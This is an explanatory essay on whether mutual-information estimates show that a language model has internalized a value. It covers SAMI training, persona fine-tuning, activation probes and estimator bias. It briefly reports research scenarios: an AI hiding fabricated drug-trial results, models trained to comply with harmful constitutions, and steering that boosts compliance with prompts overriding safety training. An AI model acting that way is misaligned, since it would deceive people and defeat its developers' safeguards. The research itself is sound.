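# Limits of mutual information estimates as evidence that a model has internalized a value

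## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers usually want its replies to follow written principles such as "be concise" or "be honest", but it is hard to find out whether training has achieved this. One approach measures the mutual information between a principle and the model's replies. This quantity, from information theory, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is high if someone who sees only the replies can tell which principle applied, and zero if the replies look the same under every principle.

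A high estimate of mutual information between a principle and a model's outputs can easily lead to a much larger conclusion, that the model has internalized the principle. Published work comes close to this. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained models to increase this quantity, a method they call SAMI, and describe the result as a model that has learned to follow constitutions, meaning short lists of principles. Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, go a little further and offer a lower bound on mutual information as a sign of "principle encoding" and a proxy for "constitutional adherence". Encoding a principle, adhering to it and holding it as a value are three different things.

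### Where a principle can act

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The prompt is the text it starts from, which normally contains the user's question and often a system message with the developer's standing instructions. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same between conversations. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes, and they differ with every text. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a working model's parameters using a comparatively small set of examples.

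A developer can get short answers by writing "be concise" in the system message or by fine-tuning the model on concise replies until it gives them without being asked. A user may see no difference between the two until somebody deletes the system message.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure of uncertainty behind all this is entropy, which Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), introduced for messages on telegraph and telephone lines. For a principle C that takes the value c with probability p(c), the entropy is

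H(C) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over all the principles in play. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. (Machine-learning code mostly uses natural logarithms, so it pays to check the unit before comparing two papers.) Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and then equals the logarithm of their number: 1 bit for two principles, 3.46 bits for eleven.

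Seeing the reply Y usually removes some of that uncertainty. What remains, on average, is the conditional entropy

H(C|Y) = −Σ p(c,y) log p(c|y)

and mutual information is the difference:

I(C;Y) = H(C) − H(C|Y)

Shannon showed that conditional entropy never exceeds the original entropy, so mutual information is never negative. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric, since H(C) − H(C|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). Knowing either the principle or the reply reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount, so mutual information does not show the direction of causation.

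A small example makes the scale concrete. An experimenter flips a fair coin to decide whether the prompt contains "be concise" or "be thorough". The model's replies are either short or long, and in 90% of cases the length matches the principle. Before seeing the reply, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty about which principle the prompt contained. After seeing a short reply, the observer can put 90% on "be concise" and 10% on the alternative, and by the symmetry of the set-up a long reply leaves the same odds the other way round. Writing H(0.9) for the entropy of a two-way choice with those odds,

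H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits

which leaves a mutual information of 1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits, or about 0.37 nats. The textbook version of this set-up is a faulty disk drive. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, describes one that flips one stored bit in ten, and the arithmetic is identical.

The scale is unintuitive. A match rate of 75% gives 0.19 bits, 90% gives just over half of the available bit, and even 99% gives only 0.92 bits.

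The figure also doesn't depend on whether the model tends to follow the instruction or do the opposite. H(0.1) equals H(0.9), so a model that does the opposite nine times out of ten, writing at length when told to be concise and briefly when told to be thorough, still scores 0.53 bits. An observer who has learned the pattern can infer the instruction from this model's output just as well. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of the theory, calling the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

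The figure also depends on the mix of prompts the experimenter chooses. If "be concise" appears in nine prompts out of ten instead of half of them, and the model's match rate stays at 90%, the mutual information drops to 0.21 bits even though the model hasn't changed. The observer learns much less from the reply because "be concise" was already the likely answer. Mutual information is highest when the odds are equal. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives 1 − H(p) as the most that a two-way channel with error rate p can reliably carry per use.

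Real replies depend on the question as well as on the principle, so researchers usually work with conditional mutual information, which holds the query X fixed:

I(C;Y|X) = H(C|X) − H(C|Y,X)

If half of the queries are yes-or-no questions, which the model answers briefly under either principle, and the model keeps its 90% match rate on the other half, the conditional mutual information is the average of 0 and 0.53, or 0.27 bits. An observer who saw the replies without the queries would get only 0.17 bits, because a short reply might be due to the question. Fränken and colleagues set out to raise this conditional quantity, with constitutions in place of single principles.

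### What internalizing a principle would involve

"Internalized" has no agreed definition in this literature, and testing for it requires one. A workable definition is a disposition, stored in the model's parameters, that guides its choices when nobody has stated the principle. This definition implies four marks of an internalized value: it works without the prompt, carries over to situations unlike those in training, withstands contrary instructions or incentives, and causally drives the model's choices rather than merely accompanying them.

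The marks matter separately because a model can show one without another, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers wrote a constitution of values and had a model write short first-person reflections based on it. They inserted these into about a tenth of the documents used for pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general text. Some of their three-billion-parameter models saw the reflections from the start, others only near the end. All then received the same fine-tuning. To test for what they call internalization, the researchers asked questions with four choices, only one of which complied with the constitution. They also tested the models on moral dilemmas that training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or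 hide them to keep the drug available. Finally, they tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

Models trained on the reflections from the start did best on the constitution questions and chose more aligned actions in the dilemmas. Late exposure barely helped on the constitution questions and did not help with the dilemmas. But the late-exposure models resisted jailbreaks better than those that had seen the reflections only in the original pass. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthened the refusal mechanisms the models acquired in fine-tuning. If so, a model can resist pressure because it refuses readily, without having much of a general value that leads it to refuse.

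Withstanding pressure also has to be a matter of degree, because enough training can change almost any behaviour. A definition that required complete resistance would exclude every existing model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that when later training rewards breaking rules a model has learned, those rules at best slow the change. Such training changes the model's parameters, so a model that gives way may have lost a value it once had. A contrary instruction in the prompt does not change the parameters, so it is a cleaner test of whether the model has the value.

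Establishing the causal mark requires intervening on the model as well as observing it. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to favouring one value over another, such as privacy over autonomy. They then pushed the activations along such a direction while the model answered, and another model judged which value each reply had protected, on a scale from −100 to 100. Across eight pairs of values in one seven-billion-parameter model, the gap between pushing one way and pushing the other averaged 42.8 points, against 3.2 for random directions, though the effect was small for honesty against wellbeing. This is evidence that something inside the model affects its choices, but it doesn't show how the model acquired it or whether it would survive an instruction to ignore it.

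This is a high standard, and many uses of a model don't require meeting it. A company that runs a customer-service assistant writes the system message and includes it in every conversation. It wants the model to follow that message reliably, and to follow a different one when the policy changes. A value fixed in the parameters could interfere with this. Fränken and colleagues, for example, included "talk like a pirate" among their principles for summaries, which presumably no one wants a model to internalize. They say the likely benefit of their method is in steering models through system messages. Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) use no training in *Reflect*. They put the constitution in the prompt, have the model evaluate and criticise its own draft against the principles, and then ask it to revise the draft. They report that this improves conformity even to principles quite distinct from those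 emphasised in the model's fine-tuning.

On this weaker view, whether the model "really" holds the principle is a distraction, and a measure of how well replies track stated principles measures roughly the right thing. The view is reasonable when someone trustworthy controls the prompt and has foreseen the situations that matter. It is less reassuring in the cases where people use the word "internalized", such as when the prompt omits the principle, when a user is trying to talk the model out of it, or when the person writing the system message may not be trustworthy.

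### Three measurements that share a name

"Mutual information between a principle and a model" can describe three quite different experiments.

In a prompted measurement, the experimenter puts different principles into the prompt and measures how well the replies reveal which one was there. The example with short and long replies was of this kind, and so is SAMI, where the constitution is always in the prompt. The result describes how strongly replies depend on an instruction. A value that the model already has can lower the score, because the instruction then changes less. For example, a model that writes concisely whatever its prompt says has a prompted mutual information of exactly zero for concision. *MedConstBench* (2026), which tested ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions, shows how this might happen. Beneficence, the principle of acting for the patient's good,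 scored high at baseline and barely moved under any constitution, while autonomy and justice started lower and moved most. However, those are behaviour scores and not bits, and beneficence may have had no room left to rise.

In an unprompted measurement, the principle comes from the model's training instead of the prompt. The measurement tests whether replies to ordinary requests reveal which principle a model was trained on. This requires several models trained on different principles, because with a single model trained on a single principle, C has only one possible value and its entropy is zero.

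Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, ran an experiment of this kind, though they reported classification scores instead of mutual information. They fine-tuned three openly available models on eleven personas (sarcastic, loving, poetic and so on), each defined by a constitution of about ten first-person statements. Then they trained a separate classifier to name the persona from a reply. To distinguish trained personas from role-play, they added instructions such as one telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to its real identity. Personas set only by a system message often reverted to the generic helpful assistant, while fine-tuned ones held up best on average.

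In another test, the original model wrote the first answer, and the persona model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 after the full training procedure and 0.66 to 0.84 after only the first stage, where 1 is perfect.

This is considerably closer to evidence of internalization than a prompted measurement is, because it bears directly on whether the value operates without the prompt and withstands contrary instructions. But the researchers report that character training changes manner more than content, so a classifier that detects a loving tone does not yet show that the model chooses kindness when doing so means giving up something else.

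The remaining kind, an activation measurement, uses the model's internal activations instead of its replies. A researcher labels each text, for example with the principle that applies to it, and trains a probe (a small classifier) to predict the label from the activations. Che and Wu used a related label, which of two conflicting values the reply would favour. From activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, they predicted violations of the stated priority with a score of 0.79 to 0.88. The score is the chance that their method ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.68 to 0.70.

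When they applied readouts trained on requests with explicit priorities to requests that stated none, the readouts from activations still scored 0.73 to 0.79, while the text classifier fell to around chance. That classifier only counted words, and a better one might close some of the gap. Even so, the activations evidently carried information about the upcoming choice that the request's vocabulary did not.

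The same model can score high on one of these measurements and zero on another. If a model has been fine-tuned so strongly towards concision that system messages no longer affect the length of its replies, its prompted score is zero, but its replies may immediately reveal its training. A model that obeys every system message and has no preference of its own shows the opposite pattern. A probe might read "be concise" from the activations of both models, since both have processed the words. Anyone quoting a figure therefore has to say which experiment produced it.

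### The five premises

With the terms defined, we can state the assumptions behind inferring an internalized value from high mutual information.

1. The quantity concerns the model's own value. The dependence between the principle and whatever the researcher read has to reflect a disposition in the parameters, and not only the presence of an instruction in the prompt.
2. The estimate is close to the quantity. Nobody can sum over every reply a model might write, so a published figure comes from an estimator, a procedure that approximates the value from a finite sample. Often it approximates only a lower bound, which may sit far below the truth.
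3. The comparison set makes the number about the principle. Every such figure rests on telling one principle apart from some alternatives. If the alternative to "be concise" is "talk like a pirate", an observer can succeed by looking for nautical vocabulary and never consider length.
4. The model uses what an observer can decode. A trace of the principle in the replies or the activations has to play a part in producing the model's choices.
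5. What the model uses in the test, it also holds elsewhere. The same disposition has to operate when the prompt omits the principle, when the situation is unfamiliar, and when something pushes the other way.

The inference requires all five premises. If one fails, the model might still satisfy all four marks, but the mutual information estimate would not be the reason to believe that it does.

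## What mutual information between a stated principle and a response measures

Suppose a researcher could compute the mutual information between a constitution and a model's replies exactly. Estimation would no longer be a concern, but the first premise, that a high figure reflects a value the model itself holds, would still need to be examined. SAMI is a good test case because the approach started there and because SAMI trains the model directly to increase mutual information.

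### How SAMI trains and tests a model

Fränken and colleagues began with base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. They hypothesised that such a model already has a weak statistical connection between a written principle and the behaviour it describes. SAMI strengthens that connection without human ratings or example answers.

The method needs a "principle writer", a second model that writes each principle and its opposite. For the dialogue experiment, Claude Opus wrote principles of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers shortened the text by hand. Combining the principles and their opposites gave four constitutions: helpful and harmless, helpful but not harmless, harmless but not helpful, and neither. Under the unhelpful principles, the model should give vague and ambiguous answers. Under the harmful ones, it should answer every request directly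 and "disregard ethical and legal integrity".

For each query, training then goes as follows.

1. The program draws two constitutions, and the model answers the query once under each.
2. The program computes how probable each answer would be under each constitution, which gives a two-by-two grid.
3. It adjusts the parameters so that each answer becomes likelier under the constitution that produced it, relative to the other constitution and to the other answer.

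Repeating this raises a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. The procedure does not specify which constitution is good. If the query asks for help with a burglary, training equally rewards refusal under the harmless constitution and compliance under the harmful one.

The training had three rounds, of 2, 4 and 6 gradient steps (a gradient step is one adjustment of the parameters). Each round restarted from the base model and used answers that the previous round's model had written, so the final dialogue model is only six steps away from the base model. The researchers kept the training short because too much of it can make a model produce gibberish.

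As a test, the trained version of Mistral 7B and the original answered the same 250 ordinary requests and 250 harmful ones, with the helpful-and-harmless constitution in the prompt. GPT-4 then judged which answer fitted the constitution better. After a correction for answer length, the trained model won 66% of the comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on harmful ones. It also narrowly beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, winning 57% of the comparisons on harmful requests and slightly fewer on ordinary ones.

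A later experiment used the larger Llama 3 70B and twenty principles for summarising Reddit posts, such as "scientific", "skeptical" and "minimalist". The researchers trained the model on fifteen principles and held out five. When the model reasoned about how to apply its constitution before summarising, it won 68% of comparisons with the base model on the trained principles and 67% on the held-out ones.

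These results support Fränken and colleagues' claim that a model can learn to follow constitutions. But every test included the constitution in the prompt, so none measured whether the trained model had become more harmless by default.

The held-out result is evidence against a stronger reading. After SAMI training, the model improved about as much on the five principles it was never trained on as on the fifteen it was. The simplest explanation is that training made replies depend more on whatever constitution the prompt contains. The researchers acknowledge that their approach could also help train models to follow harmful principles.

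*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2025) tested SAMI on a wider mix of tasks, from coding to role-play, with support from the Stanford group behind the original SAMI work. Answers from a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave too weak a training signal, so its instruction-tuned version wrote the training answers. GPT-4 first judged replies by how well they fitted the stated principles. The SAMI model won 58% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on good examples and 57.5% with one trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

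When GPT-4 picked the better answer without any principles to judge by, all three models won between 49% and 51% of their comparisons. Govande had expected this, because SAMI magnifies the contrast between opposing principles and should matter little when nothing steers the model toward either one. The result is only weak evidence about the model's defaults, because general quality is not the same as adherence to particular principles.

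A second experiment, on grade-school mathematics, shows a different limitation. SAMI raised Mistral 7B's single-attempt accuracy by 1.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on good examples raised it by 3.2%. The two principles were "write in LaTeX" (a typesetting format) and "think step by step", and Govande suspects that SAMI was less effective because it treated them as equally important. Mutual information doesn't measure importance, so one bit of information about typesetting counts as much as one bit about reasoning.

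No one seems to have independently replicated SAMI's original experiments, although other work has used its objective. Seneque and colleagues built a version of it into ENIGMA after finding that a more literal adaptation made each training step about ten times slower.

### Four models and a harmful request

In a small example, an experimenter sends harmful requests to four models, flipping a fair coin each time to decide whether the prompt contains a "harmless" or a "not harmless" constitution, and records only whether the model refuses or complies. The coin flip carries 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between the constitution and the response cannot exceed 1 bit for any model.

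| Model | Under "harmless" | Under "not harmless" | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | refuses | complies | 1 bit |
| Always refuses | refuses | refuses | 0 bits |
| Always complies | complies | complies | 0 bits |
| Contrarian | complies | refuses | 1 bit |

The experimenter can infer the coin flip with certainty from the obedient model's reply, so the score is one bit. Replies from the model that always refuses and the model that always complies leave the experimenter at even odds, so both models score zero. The contrarian model scores one bit, like the obedient model, because mutual information is the same whether a model follows an instruction or reverses it.

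The model that always refuses and the model that helps any burglar who asks tie for the lowest mutual information, although someone looking for the model that values harmlessness would presumably pick the one that always refuses.

Real models are less clear-cut. Write a for the probability that a model refuses under the harmless constitution and b for the probability that it refuses under the harmful one. Then

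I(C;Y) = H((a + b)/2) − [H(a) + H(b)]/2

where H(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with odds p and 1 − p. Swapping a and b leaves the result unchanged, so the direction of the effect drops out. Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b, which turns every refusal into compliance and vice versa, changes nothing either. The formula measures only how differently the model behaves under the two constitutions.

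Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests under the harmless constitution and 60% under the harmful one, which tells it to comply. It scores 0.21 bits. After more training, it refuses 95% under the harmful constitution. Most people would say the model now holds the value more firmly, yet its score has dropped to 0.01 bits. A model that refuses 5% of harmful requests under the harmless constitution and 1% under the harmful one gets the same score.

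The property that does raise the score is usually called steerability. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) call a model steerable if its replies express each requested value at about the requested strength. This is a stricter test than mutual information, since the contrarian model would fail it. Whether steerability is good depends on who is steering. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) treats its absence as a defect, because the model often sticks to the assistant persona its developer trained into it when that persona conflicts with a user's aim. This is annoying for a user who wants convincing role-play, but a developer who wants a stable value hopes for similar resistance.

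*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measures how strongly models endorse actions that limit people's rights, once with a prompt favouring government power and once with a prompt favouring individual rights. It treats the gap between the two as "susceptibility to prompt-based manipulation", whereas SAMI's objective would reward widening a gap of this kind. Gemma 3 27B had a large gap in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages.

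Steerability is also too common to identify a model's values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, dilemmas between values such as security and self-direction. In one dilemma, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, and a model might have to argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist or from no assigned position. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when the role favoured it and least strongly when the role opposed it, with the neutral answer in between. Almost every model in the study would therefore get a score above zero for almost every value, including values that conflict with each other. The study also found that some values were harder to redirect than others when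 the prompt cast them in a negative light.

A low score doesn't show that a value is firmly held, because a model that always complies also scores low, as does one that fails to understand its constitution. A strong default preference doesn't guarantee firmness either. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared how easily context pushed models towards each side of a moral choice. Models generally moved more easily towards the option they already preferred. However, the study found no clear correlation between the size of the default preference and the imbalance in steering, and some models with a very strong preference were easier to push away from it than towards it.

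### What the coin flip establishes

Mutual information alone doesn't show the direction of causation, but a prompted measurement is a randomised experiment, so the direction is known. The experimenter picks the constitution at random, so neither the query nor the model can have influenced the choice, and any dependence between the constitution and the reply must come from the constitution's effect on the reply.

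The cause, however, is the text in the prompt. The model's parameters determine how large the effect is, but they are identical under both constitutions. A hotel manager could run the same experiment by telling a random half of the receptionists to offer free upgrades and the other half not to. If the upgrades follow the instructions, the manager learns that the staff do as they are told, but not which of them would be generous without instructions.

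SAMI does vary the parameters, because it compares a model before and after training. The comparison supports the causal conclusion that training made replies depend more strongly on the constitution. This change is stored in the parameters, so in one sense the model has internalized something. But it has internalized something closer to "follow the constitution in the prompt" than to "be harmless", and the two conflict when the prompt contains the harmful constitution.

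Training with a principle in the prompt might still change what the model does without it, but some evidence suggests that the effect can be small. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt and removed that line for the test. The model reliably answered in English but still often used capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

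Something similar could happen with SAMI, because its training prompts always contain the constitution. The comparison is loose, because SAMI contrasts answers under different constitutions, while Tan and colleagues trained the model only to imitate examples.

A behaviour that disappears in this way can come back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined two such behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and found that prompts brought a behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state similar to the one from training, although the evidence is correlational. Such a model could score high on a prompted measurement and close to zero on an unprompted one.

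### Taking the principle out of the prompt

An unprompted version of the harmful-request experiment would need two copies of a model, one trained on the harmless constitution and one on the harmful constitution. The experimenter would send both the same requests, with no constitution in the prompt, and measure how well the replies reveal which copy wrote them. A copy that always refuses would no longer lower the score, which would reach its maximum of one bit if the other copy always complied.

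Training separate copies of a model on different constitutions also supports a stronger causal conclusion. If the experimenter assigns the constitutions at random and otherwise trains the copies identically, the difference in their replies comes from training and is stored in the parameters, as the first premise requires. With only one copy per constitution, the measured difference would also include accidental differences between training runs, so a careful experiment would train several copies on each.

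Maiya and colleagues' method for training personas suits this kind of test. A teacher model answered requests with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answered the same requests without it. Fine-tuning then taught the model in training to prefer the teacher's answers, which is a fairly direct way to move a principle from the prompt into the parameters.

Mutual information measures how well responses distinguish the models, but it doesn't identify what distinguishes them. It would still be 1 bit for the two copies if training had backfired and the copy trained on the harmful constitution was the one that refused. It could also be 1 bit if both copies refused every time and one always signed off with "Stay safe!". An experimenter who records only refusals would miss that difference, but a classifier reading the whole text would detect it. Including more of the text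 can raise the mutual information but cannot lower it, whether or not the extra detail is related to the value.

When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic persona versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined, but in different styles. The poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, and the casual one said it wasn't really comfortable helping. Suppose a classifier correctly identified which of eleven personas wrote a response 95% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the other ten. It would recover 3.0 of the 3.46 bits available about the persona, even if all eleven models made the same decision about every request.

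Maiya and colleagues used a different test to find out what their models had come to prefer. They offered a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model then inferred the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 such replies to rank about 150 traits by how readily the model chose them. The rankings of three different models had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution.

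This test shows the direction in which a model's traits changed, which mutual information cannot. Three models with different starting points moved towards the same traits, and the researchers also found that training suppressed opposing traits such as arrogance. But the preferences are still mostly about manner, and the model gives up nothing by choosing to sound supportive.

### Whether prompted and unprompted values share machinery

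Defenders of the prompted measurement can reasonably reply that a model must represent harmlessness in some form and turn that representation into behaviour, whether it is following an instruction to be harmless or holds harmlessness as a value. If both cases rely on the same internal mechanisms, a high prompted score is at least indirect evidence that those mechanisms exist.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested how far this is true, using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, achievement and power. They took 26,334 opening queries from real conversations and had models answer each one twice, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that told the model to prioritise a particular value. Another model labelled whether each answer expressed the value.

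The researchers then averaged the activations separately for answers that expressed the value and answers that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the model's activations associated with expressing the value. They did this twice for each value, once with the unprompted answers and once with the prompted answers. The two directions pointed partly the same way.

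Han and colleagues tested whether the overlap mattered by adding each direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B while it answered questions about its values. They then removed the part each direction shared with its counterpart and repeated the test. The table gives the increase in the expressed value, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Direction added to the activations | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
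|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the overlap cut the unprompted direction's effect on the questionnaire by nearly three-quarters, but the prompted direction's by only about a quarter. On free-form answers, both lost about half their effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, what remained of the unprompted direction had almost no effect on free-form answers. Some of this loss is expected, because removing the overlap also shortens the direction, which weakens its effect. Still, much of what drives unprompted expression of a value in these models seems to drive prompted expression too.

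Results were similar for individual neurons, the small units whose outputs add up to the network's activations. In Qwen2.5 7B, neurons aligned with the shared part outnumbered those specific to either kind of expression at every threshold the researchers tried. Amplifying the shared neurons in that model raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.86 for neurons specific to prompted expression and 0.39 for those specific to unprompted expression. But in a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, amplifying any of the three groups lowered the average score.

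The reply therefore has some support, and a prompted score has some relevance to what a model does unprompted. But the study also found an effect specific to prompting. When the researchers subtracted each unprompted direction from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences pointed in similar directions regardless of the value. Pushing activations that way made models more compliant in general, including with system prompts that conflicted with their safety training. Part of what a prompted measurement picks up may therefore be a readiness to obey, unrelated to the value in the prompt.

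A model can also express a value "unprompted" in this sense without holding it, because the researchers chose queries relevant to the ten values. In one, a user asks how to get a higher salary, and an answer that recommended seeking promotions and learning new skills counted as expressing achievement. Such a query more or less prompts the model to express the value, even when the system prompt is empty.

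The larger difficulty is that the researchers found working directions for all ten values in the same model, though Schwartz's theory treats some of these values as opposites, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In a set of text-based games, Qwen2.5 7B sought power more when pushed along its power direction and less when pushed along its benevolence direction. High prompted scores for both values would confirm that the model can express either one, but would not show which it puts first when nobody has told it to choose.

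## Bias and variance in estimates of mutual information

The four-model example assumed known refusal rates. A real experimenter has a few hundred or a few thousand replies and must infer the probabilities from them, which puts the second premise, that the estimate is close to the quantity, in doubt. Mutual information is the average logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

I(C;Y) = Σ p(c,y) log [p(c,y) / (p(c) p(y))]

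The ratio compares how often a principle and a reply occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It is hard to estimate because a language model can write so many different replies that a sample rarely contains the same one twice. An estimate can have both bias, which is its average error over many repetitions of the experiment, and variance, which is how much the estimate varies between repetitions.

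In the worst case, no method can reliably estimate mutual information from a finite sample. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) describes two numbers, X and Y, that are independent except that, with a small probability ε, Y is almost exactly −X. If ε is one in ten thousand, a sample of a thousand pairs has a 90% chance of containing no such pairs, in which case it looks just like independent data. But the mutual information is at least aε, where a grows as Y gets closer to −X in those rare pairs, so it can be arbitrarily large.

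A short list of principles limits the damage, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the list. If a model heeds ten equally likely principles in only one reply in ten thousand, missing that reply costs the estimate at most 0.0002 nats. (The developer may still care a great deal about that one reply.)

### Counting

The simplest method is to sort replies into a few types, such as refusals, short answers and long answers, count how often each type occurs under each principle, and put the observed fractions into the formula. This plug-in estimate is biased upward. Even if the principles have no effect, refusals will by chance be slightly more common under one than another, and any such difference makes the estimate positive. The estimate can't be negative, so no negative errors offset these.

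The size of the bias follows from a standard approximation. A plug-in entropy is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats, where m is the number of possible outcomes and N the number of samples. Mutual information equals H(C) + H(Y) − H(C,Y). In a table with r rows (principles) and k columns (response types), the joint entropy H(C,Y) has the most outcomes and so the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign:

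bias ≈ [(rk − 1) − (r − 1) − (k − 1)] / (2N) = (r − 1)(k − 1) / (2N) nats

With ten principles, eight response types and 250 replies, the bias is 9 × 7 / 500, or about 0.13 nats, when response type does not depend on principle. This equals 0.18 bits, almost the mutual information between instruction and reply length for a model whose reply length matches a two-way instruction 75% of the time. Ten times as many replies would cut the bias to about 0.013 nats.

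Estimating conditional mutual information takes even more data, because each query requires its own table. If the experimenter spreads N replies evenly over five queries, the bias is about five times as large. With a hundred queries, keeping the bias at 0.13 nats would take 25,000 replies.

An experimenter can estimate the bias without a formula by using a shuffled-label baseline. The experimenter keeps the replies, reassigns the principle labels among them at random and recomputes the estimate. Shuffling removes any real connection between labels and replies but preserves the number of replies and the frequency of each type, so the new estimate reflects only chance. In the example, a thousand shuffles would average about 0.13 nats, and about one in twenty would exceed 0.165. An estimate of 0.20 nats from the real labels would be good evidence of some effect, since only about one shuffle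 in 500 would reach it, but well over half of that estimate would be bias.

For conditional mutual information, the experimenter should shuffle labels only among replies to the same query. If the estimator uses a trained network, the experimenter should also retrain the network on each shuffled copy, or the baseline won't reflect its tendency to memorise chance patterns in the data.

Subtracting the shuffled average works reasonably well when the dependence is weak. When each principle reliably produces its own type of response, most cells of the table stay empty, so the bias is smaller than under shuffling and subtraction overcorrects. An alternative is to extrapolate to infinite data, since the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the example, 125 replies would give an estimate of about 0.25 nats and 250 would give about 0.13. A straight line through these estimates, plotted against 1/N,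 reaches the correct value of zero at 1/N = 0.

Confidence intervals need similar care. The usual bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, as if the sample were the true distribution. This roughly doubles the 0.13 nats of accidental dependence already in the sample. For this reason, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, warn against both bootstrapping and cross-validation, and use non-overlapping subsets of the data instead.

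### Nearest neighbours

Sorting replies into eight types discards most of the text, and activations don't fit into a table because they are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearest-neighbour methods work with the numbers directly. The program finds the distance from each data point to its k-th nearest neighbour in X and Y together, where k is a small number such as 3. It then counts how many points lie within that distance in X alone (n_x) and in Y alone (n_y).

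If X and Y are independent, the fraction of points close to a given point in both variables, k/N, should be about the product of the fractions close to it in each, (n_x/N)(n_y/N). The mutual information estimate is roughly the average of log [kN / (n_x n_y)] over all points, which is near zero under independence and positive when points that are close in X also tend to be close in Y. The common version, KSG, replaces the logarithm with a similar function that adjusts for small counts.

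KSG works well with a few dimensions and badly with many, because in many dimensions all the points are about equally far apart. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues placed 1 bit of dependence in a single pair of coordinates and added irrelevant ones. With up to 10,000 samples, KSG couldn't get within 0.1 bits of the true value once each variable had 13 dimensions.

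The tests also included embeddings from a protein language model, which are lists of 1,024 numbers and probably the closest thing in the tests to a language model's activations. The KSG estimates ranked the datasets well by how much dependence they contained, but were too low, by different amounts for proteins and images of digits. A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the shape of their activations rather than from the dependence itself.

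Gowri and colleagues address this problem by compressing each variable to eight numbers before applying KSG. They train the compression so that a network can reconstruct each variable from its own eight numbers and, as far as possible, from the other variable's. In the test with one useful pair of coordinates, the method needed no more than 4,000 samples however many irrelevant dimensions they added. The compression can fail when knowing one variable doesn't change the average of the other, even if it changes the spread.

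### Trained critics

A critic is a neural network T(x,y) that assigns a score to a pair. The researcher trains it to give high scores to true pairs, such as a principle and a reply written under it, and low scores to pairs mismatched by shuffling. The ideal score is the logarithm of the ratio in the definition of mutual information, plus a constant. Two well-known estimators are MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) and NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan):

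MINE: average of T over true pairs − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

NWJ: average of T over true pairs − average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs

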